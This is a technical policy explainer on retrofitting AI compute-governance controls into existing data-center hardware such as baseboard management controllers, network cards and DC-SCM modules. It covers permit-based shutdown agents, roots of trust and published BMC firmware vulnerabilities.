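# Retrofitting AI compute controls through baseboard controllers, network cards and server hardware

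## The hardware around an AI chip and what a retrofit can change

Compute controls are technical means of checking or enforcing rules on how people use accelerators, which are chips built for AI computation, such as Nvidia GPUs and Google TPUs. Developers train large models on clusters of many thousands of accelerators. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* that anyone can copy data and algorithms, whereas accelerators are physical goods from a supply chain that runs through very few companies. A government that wants to oversee AI development can therefore start with accelerators, because it can count them.

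However, counting chips does not reveal what they compute. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models whose training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOPs, single arithmetic steps), and a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required reporting above a similar threshold. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, finds that such rules rely on figures that developers report themselves. Neither the EU, the United States nor the United Kingdom has an independent technical way to check those figures.

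Chip designers could build a control into the accelerator's die, the piece of silicon that carries its circuits. An off-die control monitors or limits the accelerator from the equipment around it, which could be the server's management controller, its network card, its power supply or the switches that connect it to other machines. The main advantage of an off-die control is that an operator can retrofit it, meaning add it to hardware that is already built or installed in a data center.

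### The path of a training job

Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack with 72 accelerators, is a good example. The accelerators sit in flat drawers called compute trays. According to Nvidia's parts list, each tray has two host processors (CPUs), four accelerators, four network interface cards (NICs) that link to other racks, and two data processing units (DPUs), which are network cards with their own processors and operating system. Each tray also has a baseboard management controller (BMC), a small computer that monitors the server, controls its power and updates it independently of the host processors.

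A training job begins on the host processors, which load the program, fetch training data from storage and send instructions to the accelerators. Software on the host can therefore observe which code runs and which data go in, and it can refuse to start a job. But the owner controls this software. A partial remedy is a trusted execution environment, a protected mode of the processor that uses hardware keys to prove which software it loaded. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Part II*, the technical volume of a three-part report, judge that it makes records of a job harder to falsify but does not prevent a developer from running other software without checks.

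The accelerators then do the arithmetic, on data in the high-bandwidth memory beside each die. No outside component has access to as much information about the job as the accelerator itself. Nvidia's H100 has counters for operations, memory accesses, link traffic and power, according to an analysis by the research organization RAND that Ansari cites. An off-die control can use only what enters and leaves the chip, plus whatever memory the accelerator lets another device read. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) treats this as a serious handicap, because some problems in inferring a chip's activity from outside are not yet fully solved.

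Large models do not fit on one accelerator, so they are split across several that constantly exchange intermediate results. Inside the rack, this traffic runs through nine switches over NVLink, Nvidia's proprietary scale-up network. A monitor on those switches could in principle observe which accelerators work together and how much data they exchange, and disabling links would split the rack into smaller groups. But *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that tapping all traffic between accelerators would mean redesigning or modifying networking hardware that is proprietary or shares a package with the AI chip.

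Traffic for other racks leaves through the network cards and enters the slower scale-out network. For the H100, Petrie and Aarne give about 3 terabytes per second between accelerator and memory, 900 gigabytes per second over NVLink and 128 gigabytes per second over the connection toward the wider network. The farther a control sits from the die, the less data it must handle and the less of the job it can observe. A network card can inspect, encrypt, slow or block what passes through it, and some cards can read accelerator memory directly. But exchanges that stay on NVLink never reach the network cards, so a job small enough for 72 accelerators could finish with very little for them to record.

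The scale-out network carries east-west traffic, the data that machines inside the data center exchange with each other. Its switches show which racks exchange data and how much, and they can cut a rack off. They reveal the content only if the operator leaves it unencrypted or shares the key. The front-end network is separate, as in Nvidia's *Data Center Architecture*. It carries snapshots of the model to storage, as well as north-south traffic, the data that pass between the data center and the outside world. A gateway on the front-end network can therefore observe or stop a model on its way out, but it reveals almost nothing about the training that produced the model.

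The baseboard management controller (BMC) is separate from all these data paths. It has its own network, which Nvidia's *Understanding Your Grace-Blackwell Systems* describes as connecting the BMCs of the compute trays and the switch trays. The tray's BMC port runs at 1 gigabit per second, compared with 400 for each of the four cluster network cards. That is enough for commands and sensor readings but far too slow to carry a copy of the training traffic. Nvidia's user guide for the GB200 system lists management commands for power control, resets and firmware, so a BMC can switch off a server even though it cannot report what the server is computing.

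The last thing an AI chip depends on is electricity. Nvidia's *System Hardware & Components* lists eight 33-kilowatt power shelves for the newer GB300 version of the rack, and a full-rack requirement of up to 142 kilowatts. Power equipment can measure consumption and cap or cut the supply, but it cannot identify the job on its own. Ansari notes that climate simulation and financial modelling can look the same as AI training on a power meter, and that nobody has published false positive rates for detecting training this way. The size of a job is also hard to judge from its power use. Ansari reports that training BLOOM, an open language model from 2022, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of 150 kilowatts. One GB300 rack at full load draws roughly the same power but does far more arithmetic with it.

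### Four things a control may do

Proposals for compute controls often fail to distinguish between four functions that place very different demands on the hardware. Reporting sends another party a record, such as a list of the accelerators that joined a cluster. Metering adds up a quantity such as operations, hours of use or energy. Limiting caps something such as power or network bandwidth while the hardware continues to work, and disabling stops the hardware.

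Offline licensing, which O'Gara and colleagues discuss, combines several of these. An accelerator works only while it holds a valid license, so the control meters use and disables the chip when the license expires. The owner can deliver the license by any channel, and the accelerator needs no internet connection.

Reporting and metering can be useful even if a determined owner could defeat them, provided cheating would leave traces. Limits and shutdowns have to work even against an owner who no longer cares about leaving traces. Petrie and Aarne make the same distinction for their own design. Evidence of tampering is enough to verify past use, but guaranteeing future use requires the hardware to disable the accelerator before the owner can break through the protection.

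Whether a device only reports or also enforces rules affects updates too. If it only reports, its owner can install new rules whenever convenient, because each signed report identifies the rules in force. If it enforces them, the owner has a reason not to install stricter ones. Petrie and Aarne suggest expiring licenses that require a minimum software version. With a three-month license, an owner could ignore a new rule for three months at most. Shorter licenses would reduce that delay but create more work for every operator.

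### Signed firmware, secure boot and attestation

Nearly every part on the job's path runs firmware, the low-level code that operates a device. A manufacturer signs its firmware with a private key. The device holds the matching public key and uses it to confirm that the code came from the manufacturer and hasn't been altered. Under secure boot, the device makes this check whenever it starts and runs only code that passes. Rollback protection stores a version number in protected memory so that an owner cannot go back to an older signed release with a known flaw.

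The component that makes the first check is called the root of trust. Nothing earlier can verify it, and all later checks depend on its keys and its first code. Whoever controls the root of trust decides which firmware the device accepts.

Attestation lets outsiders see the result. The device uses a key unique to it to sign a statement of its identity and the firmware it is running. A verifier then looks up the corresponding public key, usually in a list from the manufacturer, and compares the firmware with the version it expects. For use among states, Petrie and Aarne prefer lists that several parties maintain and anyone can compare.

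Some of these mechanisms are already deployed. Nvidia's *Appendix B* requires GB300 trays to support secure boot and to include a Trusted Platform Module, a small component that stores keys and records of what the machine loaded at startup. But Petrie and Aarne describe physical attacks in which a device without the right defenses wrongly accepted a signature and ran unauthorized firmware. Attestation verifies the device's identity and code, but it does not establish that the sensor readings fed to that code are true, or that the device is next to the accelerators it is supposed to monitor.

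### New firmware, replaced parts and added devices

The quickest retrofit is new firmware for a part already in the server. This requires no new hardware, but whoever holds the part's signing key has to sign the firmware. Secure boot prevents a third party from installing the control without that key, and would later keep the owner from removing it. The key holder need not be the accelerator's designer because, as Petrie and Aarne observe, several manufacturers supply components for each accelerator system, and any of them could sign an update for its own part. The data center operator still has to install the update. The control's security also depends on that of the existing part, and outside auditors may struggle to confirm what firmware on a proprietary chip does. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) lists as future work a study of whether the existing processors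 in accelerator systems are capable and secure enough to run such controls.

Replacing a part gives the designer of the control more freedom. Network cards and some management modules are separate components, and Petrie and Aarne cite Amazon's use of its own network cards in NVL72 systems as evidence that swapping them is practical. A replacement requires a manufacturer willing to make the new part and an operator willing to install it. Large cloud companies already use their own protocols and custom hardware for network management and encryption, and they could replace these, probably at considerable cost. The more a part affects the accelerator's performance, the more help the replacement requires from the accelerator's designer and the operator. A new management module would disrupt a cluster much less than a new network card.

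Adding a device requires the least from manufacturers. The device might be a power sensor, a tap on a network cable or a card in a spare slot. An NVL72 tray has eight slots for drives, and operators may not use them all. Nvidia also supports a way for other companies' devices to read accelerator memory directly. But when Petrie and Aarne wrote, Nvidia's confidential computing mode blocked such reads, and they thought a sophisticated owner might be able to feed a plug-in card false data.

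The number required is a problem for added devices too. To verify claims with small margins of error, verifiers may need one sensor or tap for every data center AI chip, and so millions of devices, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's cumulative AI computing capacity at more than 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026. The number of physical chips is different because newer chips count as several H100s each, but the estimate of millions looks sound.

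### Why not wait for new chips

A control inside the accelerator would generally be harder to remove or deceive than any of these. The main argument for retrofits is that they could be in place sooner. Petrie and Aarne estimate that accelerators with integrated controls would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to replace those without them in frontier AI development, counting from the day a manufacturer starts serious work. This includes 1 to 4 years to bring the change into all leading designs and another 2.7 to 3.9 years for the older generation to lose its usefulness at the frontier. Ansari cites a separate estimate by Aarne and colleagues for on-chip controls.

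| Stage (years) | Petrie and Aarne | Aarne and colleagues, cited by Ansari |
|---|---|---|
| Design and development | 1 to 4 | 1.5 to 4 |
| Displacement or wide deployment | 2.7 to 3.9 | 4 |
| Sum | 3.7 to 7.9 | 5.5 to 8 |

The two estimates agree fairly well, but Aarne is an author of both, so each only modestly supports the other. The design stage is the less certain part of the total. Petrie and Aarne call their figure a rough estimate and explain that Nvidia does not publish its engineering schedules.

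Petrie and Aarne base their estimate for the displacement stage on work by the research institute Epoch AI, which found that older Nvidia generations tend to fall below half of total installed computing power about four years after their introduction. The Ampere generation, for example, entered the data in the second quarter of 2020 and dropped below half at the start of 2024. That pace depends on growth, because old chips lose their share mainly when buyers add many new ones. Epoch AI found that installed Nvidia computing power grew by a factor of 2.3 a year up to the end of 2024. Its more recent *AI chips* reported that the computing power of all AI chips sold per quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, so the assumption of rapid growth has held up. If growth slowed, displacement would take longer.

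Old chips also remain in existence after newer ones displace them. Epoch AI estimates that Ampere's share shrank from 62 percent to 21 percent during the year to late 2024, while its computing power fell only from 8.8 × 10^20 to 8.2 × 10^20 operations per second. The remaining Ampere computing power nearly equals that of the entire Nvidia data center stock in late 2022. An integrated control would not cover any of it.

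By Petrie and Aarne's estimate, a manufacturer that began in October 2026 would finish between mid-2030 and the autumn of 2034. They wanted controls ready for large-scale deployment by 2027 because companies plan enormous data centers for 2025 to 2030 and may still be developing AI in them afterwards. They also see a case for retrofits because governments might conclude a treaty at short notice, and because a country that export controls shut out of the newest chips would have only older ones to place under an agreement.

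Retrofits also take time. The same authors' plan for a retrofitted system calls for $10 million to $100 million, one to three years for the tamper-evident casing alone, and 10 to 40 person-years to design a suitable processor. Retrofitting is still considerably faster than replacing the world's accelerators.

### The flexHEG proposal

The system in that plan is called flexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantees), and the British research agency ARIA commissioned the report that describes it. Its two main components are a Guarantee Processor and a Secure Enclosure. The processor, which is small and ideally open source so that outsiders can audit it, collects measurements of what the accelerator does and checks them against agreed rules. It can then sign a certificate that the owner complied, without the owner having to hand over code or the model. The enclosure surrounds the hardware and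 shows signs of tampering or, in a stronger version, disables the accelerator in response. The rules can change after installation, but only if enough of the designated parties sign the update, for instance three out of five governments.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* recommends using existing technology wherever possible and designs that fit the accelerators and servers now in use, although ideally engineers would design the whole system from scratch. For a retrofit, Petrie and Aarne favor putting the Guarantee Processor on the network card, because it can act there as an interlock, a control that data must pass through to enter or leave the accelerator. The complete system is still a proposal. The prototype they mention relies on high-resolution power measurements.

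The plan includes the enclosure because the owner usually has physical possession of everything else. Nvidia's *Key Components of the DGX SuperPOD*, for example, states that the customer owns and manages the hardware in those clusters. Assessing any off-die control therefore means asking what it can observe, what it can stop, and what happens if the owner removes it. Controls that otherwise look alike can differ on the last point. Removing an accelerator's power sensor stops only the sensor's reports, and the accelerator computes as before, whereas removing its network card cuts it off from the other racks, at least until the owner fits an ordinary card in the empty slot.

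## The baseboard management controller as host for a governance agent

A BMC is harder to remove than a power sensor or a network card because it is part of the motherboard on most servers, and it can switch the whole server off. Petrie and Aarne list it among the existing components that engineers could repurpose as a Guarantee Processor. A simpler version would be a governance agent, a program in the BMC's firmware that reports on the server's accelerators and shuts the server down when the owner has no permit to run them. This agent is hypothetical, but administrators already use BMCs for many of the tasks it would perform.

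### Functions and interfaces

A BMC has its own processor, memory and firmware, and it runs on standby power as long as the server is plugged in, so it works while the host is off or after the operating system has crashed. An administrator can use it to turn the server on or off, open a remote console, change firmware, or present a remote file to the server as a disk, according to SC Media's *IPMI bug in BMCs found after 22 years, exposes 24,000-plus servers*. The BMC also provides readings of temperature, power draw and fan speed, according to Nvidia's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure*. On many servers it can set a power limit too.

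Administrators send these commands mainly through the Intelligent Platform Management Interface (IPMI), whose version 2.0 dates from 2004, or the newer Redfish, which uses the same kind of requests as a web service. Both usually run over a management network, but Network World's *Out of band, out of mind* notes that many servers ship with a single network port that the BMC and the host share.

The host's operating system can also send commands to its own BMC from inside the server. IPMI requires no separate password for this internal channel, so anyone with full control of the host can reach the BMC too. This matters for governance because the owner controls the host.

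The connection from the BMC to the accelerators is slow and carries only housekeeping data. Cloudflare's *How we used OpenBMC to support AI inference on GPUs* (2023) describes how the company's engineers traced a System Management Bus, a simple link for sensors and similar parts, from the BMC to the GPU slot in their servers. Over this link the BMC could read the GPU's temperature sensor and a small memory chip with inventory data. Cloudflare then made the temperature, manufacturer, model and serial number available through the BMC's ordinary interfaces. On Nvidia's larger accelerator boards, the server's BMC communicates with a second controller on the board instead.

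### A governance agent step by step

Suppose a regulator wants to locate 100,000 accelerators and let only licensed owners run them. With four accelerators to a server, as in the compute trays of an NVL72 rack, the agent would have to run on 25,000 BMCs. Each copy would take an inventory, sign and send a report, check for a permit, and cut the power if none arrived.

| Step | What today's BMCs can do | What the agent would need |
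|---|---|---|
| Take an inventory | Read models, serial numbers, temperature and power | A fixed list of items to report |
| Sign the report | Often check signatures on firmware | New firmware and a protected key unique to each BMC |
| Send the report | Exchange data over the management network | New firmware for scheduled reports, and a route to the regulator |
| Check the permit | No standard function | New firmware, a random number generator and a reliable timer |
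| Cut the power | Switch the server off and on | New firmware that triggers the shutdown and blocks a restart |

The inventory is the easiest step. Cloudflare's engineers compared the data from their GPU with the asset sheet that came with the hardware, and a regulator could likewise compare reports with the manufacturer's sales records. But a matching serial number does not prove that the accelerator is the one the manufacturer sold if the number is stored in a separate memory chip.

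Before signing, the agent would add the firmware version and a running number to the inventory. The running number lets the regulator notice a missing report or an old one that the owner has resent. The signature is useful only if the owner cannot copy the key. The BMC firmware that Nvidia's security team examined stored encrypted passwords alongside the keys to decrypt them. If a BMC stored its signing key as carelessly, its owner could extract the key and sign false reports on any computer.

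Sending the reports would take very little bandwidth. If each report were 10 kilobytes and every BMC sent one an hour, the 25,000 BMCs would produce 250 megabytes an hour, or less than 1 megabit per second on average. Getting the reports out of the building is harder, because Nvidia advises operators to isolate BMCs and never to connect them to the internet. The operator could run a relay that collects the reports and forwards them. The relay could withhold a report, but changing one would invalidate its signature.

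To get a permit, the agent would generate a random number and include it in a report to the regulator. If satisfied, the regulator would sign a permit containing the same number, the BMC's identity and a duration, such as 30 days. The agent would check the signature and the number before starting a countdown. Since each number is used only once, an owner could not reuse an old permit. A countdown is also safer than an expiry date, because an administrator may be able to set the BMC's clock back. Petrie and Aarne say a Guarantee Processor should have a reliable clock and a secure random number generator. They also suggest that renewal could depend on evidence that the owner's past use followed the rules.

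If the countdown ended without a new permit, the agent would warn the operator, give running jobs time to save their progress and then switch off the server. It would also have to reject later attempts to switch the server on, including from the front-panel power button. Because the BMC keeps running while the host is off, it could still receive a permit and restart the server without a visit from a technician.

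A failure of the permit service could stop machines whose owners have done nothing wrong. With 30-day permits and renewal from day 20, the service could be down for ten days before the first server lost power. Longer permits would protect operators better against such failures, but they would also let an owner keep running servers for longer after the regulator had withdrawn its license.

The shutdown has a more basic weakness. The host runs independently of the BMC, so it generally keeps running if the agent crashes or somebody deletes it. A stronger design would cut the power unless the BMC kept signalling that the permit was valid. That requires a suitable circuit on the motherboard, which new firmware cannot add.

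### What the BMC cannot observe

Because the BMC is off the main data path, its temperature and power readings can show that an accelerator is busy but not what it is computing.

A BMC agent is much better suited to rules about who may possess and run accelerators than to rules about what the accelerators compute. If one data hall with 1,000 trays answered questions from chatbot users and another of the same size trained a new model, the agents in both halls would report inventories in the same form and could report similar power readings. The agents also could not detect which trays were working together, so they could not enforce a limit on the size of a training cluster.

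Even the readings the controller does collect may be unreliable. Petrie and Aarne warn that an attacker may find it easier to fake data for a management module because the module is off the data path. The training job does not depend on the module's readings, so an owner could falsify a temperature reading without affecting the computation. By contrast, if the owner fed false data through a network card that carried the job's traffic, the job would fail.

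An agent on the BMC could learn more by using the BMC's power over the host. Nvidia's security team used a BMC's remote console to get into the host's operating system without a user's password. An agent with the same access could inspect jobs from within the operating system, but it could also copy the owner's models. Petrie and Aarne require a system without backdoors for surveillance or control, and this access would be such a backdoor. Limiting the agent to a few fixed readings would make it less informative but far easier for owners to accept.

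### The security record of BMC firmware

Anyone who can run their own code on the BMC can forge the agent's reports or ignore an expired permit. The agent therefore depends on the security of the surrounding firmware, which has a poor record.

Nvidia's offensive security team, which attacks products to find their weaknesses, analyzed a BMC firmware package from the supplier American Megatrends (AMI) that is common in data centers. Nvidia reports that the team found 18 vulnerabilities and built nine working exploits without access to the source code. The vulnerabilities involved logins, stored passwords and memory handling. One let an attacker run code on the BMC without logging in, and another let the BMC disable the host's Secure Boot. AMI patched the vulnerabilities and coordinated fixes with its customers. Nvidia also found that the firmware lacked several protections that it considers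 a baseline for modern systems, which suggests that the vulnerabilities were not isolated mistakes.

Several advisories since the start of 2025 concern the same kind of firmware. Each vulnerability has a CVE number, which identifies it in a public catalog, and most have a severity score out of 10.

| Vulnerability | What failed | Severity | Fix | Known exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMI MegaRAC, CVE-2024-54085, March 2025 | Login check | 10.0, critical | Versions 12.7 and 13.5 | Yes, by June 2025 |
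| Supermicro, CVE-2024-10237, January 2025 | Firmware signature check | High | New firmware, later found incomplete | None known to Supermicro |
| Supermicro, CVE-2025-7937 and CVE-2025-6198, September 2025 | Firmware signature check | 7.2, high, for CVE-2025-7937 | Supermicro bulletin of September 2025 | None recorded for CVE-2025-6198 |
| Supermicro, CVE-2025-12006 and CVE-2025-12007, January 2026 | Firmware signature check | 7.2, high | New firmware, still in testing when announced | None known to Supermicro |

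A 2025 vulnerability in MegaRAC, AMI's BMC software, let an attacker bypass the login, control the server remotely, tamper with firmware and even make motherboard components unusable, according to the security company Eclypsium (The Hacker News, 2025). The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency added it to its list of exploited vulnerabilities on June 25, 2025, and set a July 16 deadline for applying the fix, according to NIST's vulnerability database entry, *CVE-2024-54085*. SecurityWeek noted that the vulnerability was similar to one from 2023. When Eclypsium disclosed the 2025 vulnerability, it was still investigating whether an incomplete patch was the cause.

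Supermicro makes many of the servers that hold AI accelerators. In January 2025, its *Vulnerability Disclosure* announced a fix for a flaw, reported by a member of Nvidia's team, that let modified baseboard management controller (BMC) firmware pass the signature check. Ivanov (2025), in *Broken Trust*, reported that researchers at the security company Binarly had found a way around the fix and a similar flaw in other Supermicro products. Binarly's *Supermicro BMC firmware update validation bypass* (2025) warned that bypassing the fix could give an attacker complete control of the BMC and access to the host. For the similar flaw, MITRE's CVE record, *Supermicro BMC firmware update validation bypass* (2025), lists no exploitation but rates the technical impact as total. Supermicro's *Vulnerability Disclosure* of January 2026 covered two more failures of the signature check in over 100 products.

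The Supermicro vulnerabilities matter more for compute governance than the AMI one, even though the AMI one has the higher score. They score 7.2 because an attacker needs administrator privileges on the BMC to exploit them. The standard formula would give 9.8 if the attacker needed no privileges. The owner of a governed server already has administrator privileges, and the signature check is meant to prevent the owner from replacing the agent. The AMI vulnerability, a broken login, mostly helps outsiders, because the owner can already log in.

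More recent findings show how slowly BMC security improves. In July 2026 the security company Lava reported 36,872 BMCs that answered IPMI requests from the public internet. Of these, 24,650 disclosed a password hash before login, according to The Hacker News' *24,650 Internet-Exposed BMCs Disclose IPMI Password Hashes Before Login* (2026). Anyone with a hash can test password guesses without contacting the BMC again. The flaw is part of the IPMI 2.0 specification and has no patch, though it has had a CVE number since 2013. Help Net Security's *Exposed BMCs hand out password hashes before login* (2026) describes a test at a US company that rents out GPU servers, where Lava's researchers recovered the factory passwords of two machines. They reported the problem the same day, and the company closed the exposure.

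In August 2026, HD Moore of runZero, a company that maps devices on networks, presented 123 confirmed vulnerabilities in BMCs and similar devices from eight vendors. Network World reported that most had no patch. Moore found that about 12 percent of BMCs on internal networks could already be entered without cracking a password, and that the new vulnerabilities raised this share to roughly a third. Among devices on the internet, the share that was trivial to exploit rose from about 8 to 21 percent.

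Estimates of how many BMCs are reachable from the internet differ. Network World reported that roughly 51,000 responded to IPMI, while TechRadar's *Buggy microcontrollers making up some of the world's most important servers* gave a figure of 86,000 exposed BMCs from runZero's scans. The larger number probably includes BMCs that responded only through other interfaces. Little can be inferred from either figure about the biggest AI clusters, whose operators have good reason to isolate their management networks. A governance agent would also have to resist tampering by the owner, which isolating the network from outsiders does not prevent.

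The agent would also let outside attackers shut down thousands of servers at once if they compromised the permit service or the code that checks permits. BMCs can already switch servers off, but a common agent would give attackers one target instead of many separate management systems.

### Operator-written firmware

Even with better security, someone would have to decide who may replace the firmware. Server owners can have ordinary reasons to do so. Cloudflare, which uses the open-source BMC firmware OpenBMC, replaced its firmware in 2023 when it wanted to install GPUs in servers it already owned. With the existing fans, the GPUs could not stay below 95°C at full load. Adding a fan brought them down to 65°C, and Cloudflare's engineers then changed the BMC's fan control to respond to the GPU's temperature instead of always running the fans at full speed.

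Cloudflare valued being able to do this without depending on its server manufacturers or waiting for their updates. The same freedom would make a governance agent easy to remove. Cloudflare's engineers wrote the configuration files that determine which sensors and inventory records the BMC publishes, and under what names. An operator with the same access could omit an accelerator from a report or leave the agent out of the next firmware release. Neither change would require exploiting a vulnerability, and both are legitimate on an unregulated server.

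Many companies have this freedom. Network World reports that Supermicro's newest generation, Nvidia's BlueField network cards, Intel, Google and other large cloud companies use OpenBMC. Engineers could therefore write one governance agent for servers from many manufacturers, and outsiders could read OpenBMC's code instead of reconstructing it, as Nvidia's team had to do with AMI's. However, a flaw in the shared code could also affect servers from many manufacturers. Moore found an OpenBMC flaw that let an attacker log in as any user, and *Lights Out* (todb, 2026), runZero's disclosure of September 15, classed this authentication bypass as critical.

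Secure boot could address the ownership problem by locking the BMC to the manufacturer's signed firmware. The BMC would need an immutable root of trust, meaning that nobody can rewrite the memory holding the manufacturer's key and the first code it runs. An owner with full administrator rights could still change settings but could not install firmware that lacks the agent. A firmware update can add this lock to an installed server only if the BMC already has such a root of trust, or has unused memory that can be written once and then locked. Other servers would need a new part, such as a replaceable control module that follows the DC-SCM standard.

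The lock would make operators less able to protect themselves. When Moore presented the vulnerabilities he had found, most of which were unpatched, an operator that builds its own firmware could start on a fix or remove the affected function. An operator with locked firmware could isolate the BMC or turn off IPMI if the settings allowed it, but would otherwise have to wait for the vendor. Immutable code is a further problem because correcting a mistake in it means replacing hardware. Supermicro needed several rounds of fixes for its signature check, which shows the value of being able to change security code after the sale.

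Servers would also become harder to maintain. Cloudflare expects its servers to last five years. If a manufacturer stopped signing updates sooner, the operator could not fix new vulnerabilities or, as Cloudflare did, adapt the cooling to a different GPU. A technician who replaced a failed motherboard would also have to register the new BMC with the regulator before the server could run. In a cluster of 25,000 servers, even a 1 percent annual motherboard failure rate would mean 250 registrations a year.

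A regulator could instead let operators install any firmware and rely on attestation to detect unapproved versions. That may be enough for an agent that only reports, but attestation would not enforce a shutdown, because modified firmware could ignore a missing permit and leave the server running.

Shared control over updates could preserve more of the operator's freedom. Petrie and Aarne propose that different types of update could require approval from different parties. A change to the fan control might need only the operator's signature, while a change to the agent would also need the regulator's. For this to work, the firmware has to prevent the operator's code from interfering with the agent's. Nvidia found that AMI's firmware lacked protections including sandboxing, which isolates programs from one another. Putting the agent on a separate chip would isolate it more reliably, but every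 server would then need new hardware.

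## Replaceable control modules and open roots of trust from the Open Compute Project

On some newer servers, a separate chip for the agent could be added on a plug-in card. The Open Compute Project (OCP), an industry group whose members share designs for data center equipment, publishes a standard for such cards called the Data Center Secure Control Module (DC-SCM). The standard moves the BMC and the security chips from the motherboard to a small, replaceable board. A regulator could then supply its own module, with its own firmware and signing keys, without persuading the maker of an existing BMC to change its code.

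Server companies had their own reasons to want replaceable control modules. EEJournal's *AI-Based Cybersecurity for Next-Generation Data Center Servers* explains that new threats can make the security hardware on a motherboard obsolete, and an operator might then have to replace the motherboards in tens of thousands of servers. With a DC-SCM, the operator replaces only the card. The article relies on an interview with Axiado, which sells such cards, but Cloudflare (2023) gives similar reasons as a buyer. The module lets engineers develop management and security separately from the rest of the server, and it can reduce the cost of circuit boards.

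### What the module carries

Project Argus, a module that Lenovo and Cloudflare designed to revision 2.0 of the standard, is a detailed public example. *Project Argus DC-SCM 2.0* (Nguyen, Chang and colleagues, 2023) describes a board with a BMC, a separate root-of-trust chip, a removable TPM and a programmable logic chip that passes control signals to the motherboard. The module also holds the host's startup firmware, so the server cannot start normally without the module.

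The module plugs into the motherboard through an edge connector with 168 contacts.

| Connection in Project Argus | What it allows |
|---|---|
| Standby power, up to about 20 watts | The module starts before the rest of the server |
| Enable signal | The module switches the motherboard's power on or off |
| Up to 20 slow buses | The BMC reads power supplies, voltage regulators and other parts |
| Link to firmware memory | The host loads its startup code from the module |
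| PCIe and USB | The BMC and the host exchange data |
| Programming and debugging link | The BMC reprograms logic chips on the motherboard and may debug the host processor |
| Cover switch signal (optional) | The module records that somebody opened the server |

If an agent that exists only in BMC firmware crashes, the server keeps running. The enable signal could fix this weakness, because the motherboard loses all power when the Argus module withdraws the signal and stays off until the signal returns. A regulator's module could keep the signal on only while it held a valid permit. But the root of trust does not check the firmware of the logic chip that drives the signal. That chip relies on its own secure boot, so the regulator would have to verify it separately.

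Petrie and Aarne consider a DC-SCM one of the simpler places to put a Guarantee Processor. The accelerators' performance depends little on the module, operators can swap it fairly easily, and it already has access to information such as the board's power use. But like any BMC, it is off the data path, so it is easier to feed it false information.

They also suggest that the module might be able to read accelerator memory over PCIe, the standard link for add-in cards. The connector supports fifth-generation PCIe, which carries about 4 gigabytes per second on each lane, so one lane would need about 20 seconds to copy the 80 gigabytes of memory in an H100. In that time the H100 can move about 60 terabytes through its memory, so the copy would mix data from many moments unless the job paused. The motherboard would also have to route the module's requests to the accelerators. Occasional snapshots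 seem possible on a server set up to allow them, but continuous monitoring doesn't seem feasible.

### Servers with a slot for the module

The Open Compute Project's *Server* page lists revision 2.2 as the current published specification and a group working on version 3.0. Electronic Design names Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft as adopters. Lenovo publishes service instructions for the module in its HS350X V3 server, and Cloudflare planned to use Argus in its next generation of servers. Suppliers also sell the modules separately. Flex (2025) offers one for revision 2.0 and another for 2.1, and Open Compute Project's *PEGATRON OCP DC-SCM 2.0* lists a third. These announcements and product pages show that a supply chain exists, but not how many modules are in use or what share of AI servers have a slot.

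For AI training, the most important case is Nvidia's NVL72. Petrie and Aarne write that it is mostly compatible with the DC-SCM standard, with a slightly smaller module and the same electrical interface. Nvidia (2024), which they quote, confirms that its engineers developed a DC-SCM design 10 percent smaller than the standard one, but does not mention the electrical interface. A regulator would have to check the interface before ordering modules. Even if it matches, a module of standard size would probably not fit in the tray.

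Servers without a slot are harder to convert. The OpenPOWER Foundation's *ac922interposer* is an adapter board that lets the AC922, an older server, accept a module built to version 1.0 of the standard. The board is meant for software development. Each server model would need its own adapter, and a server with its BMC soldered to the motherboard might have no suitable place to attach one.

### Open roots of trust

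A regulator's module would need a root of trust that the regulator controls. The root of trust would have to check firmware at startup, protect it during updates and restore it after corruption, according to Open Compute Project's *OCP Announces v1.0 of Security Requirements Documents* (2020). Caliptra, Project Cerberus and OpenTitan are public designs that perform such tasks in different places in the hardware.

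| | Caliptra | Project Cerberus | OpenTitan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia | Microsoft | Google and the nonprofit lowRISC |
| Location | A block inside a larger chip | A controller between a processor and its firmware memory | Usually a separate chip |
| Who signs | The chip's maker, with an optional second signature from the owner | The server's maker or operator, who signs a list of permitted firmware | The maker signs the first replaceable code, and the owner signs what follows |
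| What it measures at startup | Its own firmware and that of the surrounding chip | The firmware in the memory it guards | Its own firmware and any other code the owner specifies |
| Retrofit | Requires a new chip | Possible on a new board or module | Possible on a new board or module |

A root of trust measures firmware by computing a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anybody alters the code. In all three projects, the device can derive its signing keys from a secret unique to the chip combined with the hash of the next piece of firmware, so altered firmware produces different keys. For attestation, the device signs its hashes together with a random number from the verifier, so the owner cannot resend an old report. A chain of certificates links the signing key to the manufacturer.

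A Caliptra block inside an accelerator could report on the accelerator's own firmware, but nobody can add the block to a finished chip. The companies behind Caliptra announced it in October 2022, several months after Nvidia introduced the H100, so it can't be used on the H100s already in data centers. A Cerberus or OpenTitan chip could go on a replacement module, where it would measure the BMC and the host's startup firmware. Its only information about an older accelerator would be what the accelerator reports.

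Who holds the keys matters just as much. OpenTitan lets the right to sign firmware pass to a new owner after manufacture, so an operator could hand a module over to a regulator without replacing the chip. In Argus, the manufacturer permanently burns its public keys into the root-of-trust chip, so a regulator could not take over an installed module this way, but it could order new ones with its own keys.

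Makers of commercial modules have been slow to adopt fully open chips. Argus and both of Flex's modules use ASPEED's AST1060 root-of-trust chip. Much like Cerberus, it checks firmware before the BMC and host start and filters access to their memory. Its firmware builds on an open-source project, but the chip is proprietary.

A permanent key can also remain in hardware after its cryptographic method has become insecure. Argus verifies firmware with elliptic-curve and RSA cryptography, both of which a large quantum computer could break. Data Center Frontier's *OCP Global Summit 2025 Highlights* reports that Lattice Semiconductor has introduced a family of security chips that also run newer methods meant to resist quantum attacks. An operator could install chips like these by replacing a module, which would be useful for an agreement meant to last decades.

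### One module swap

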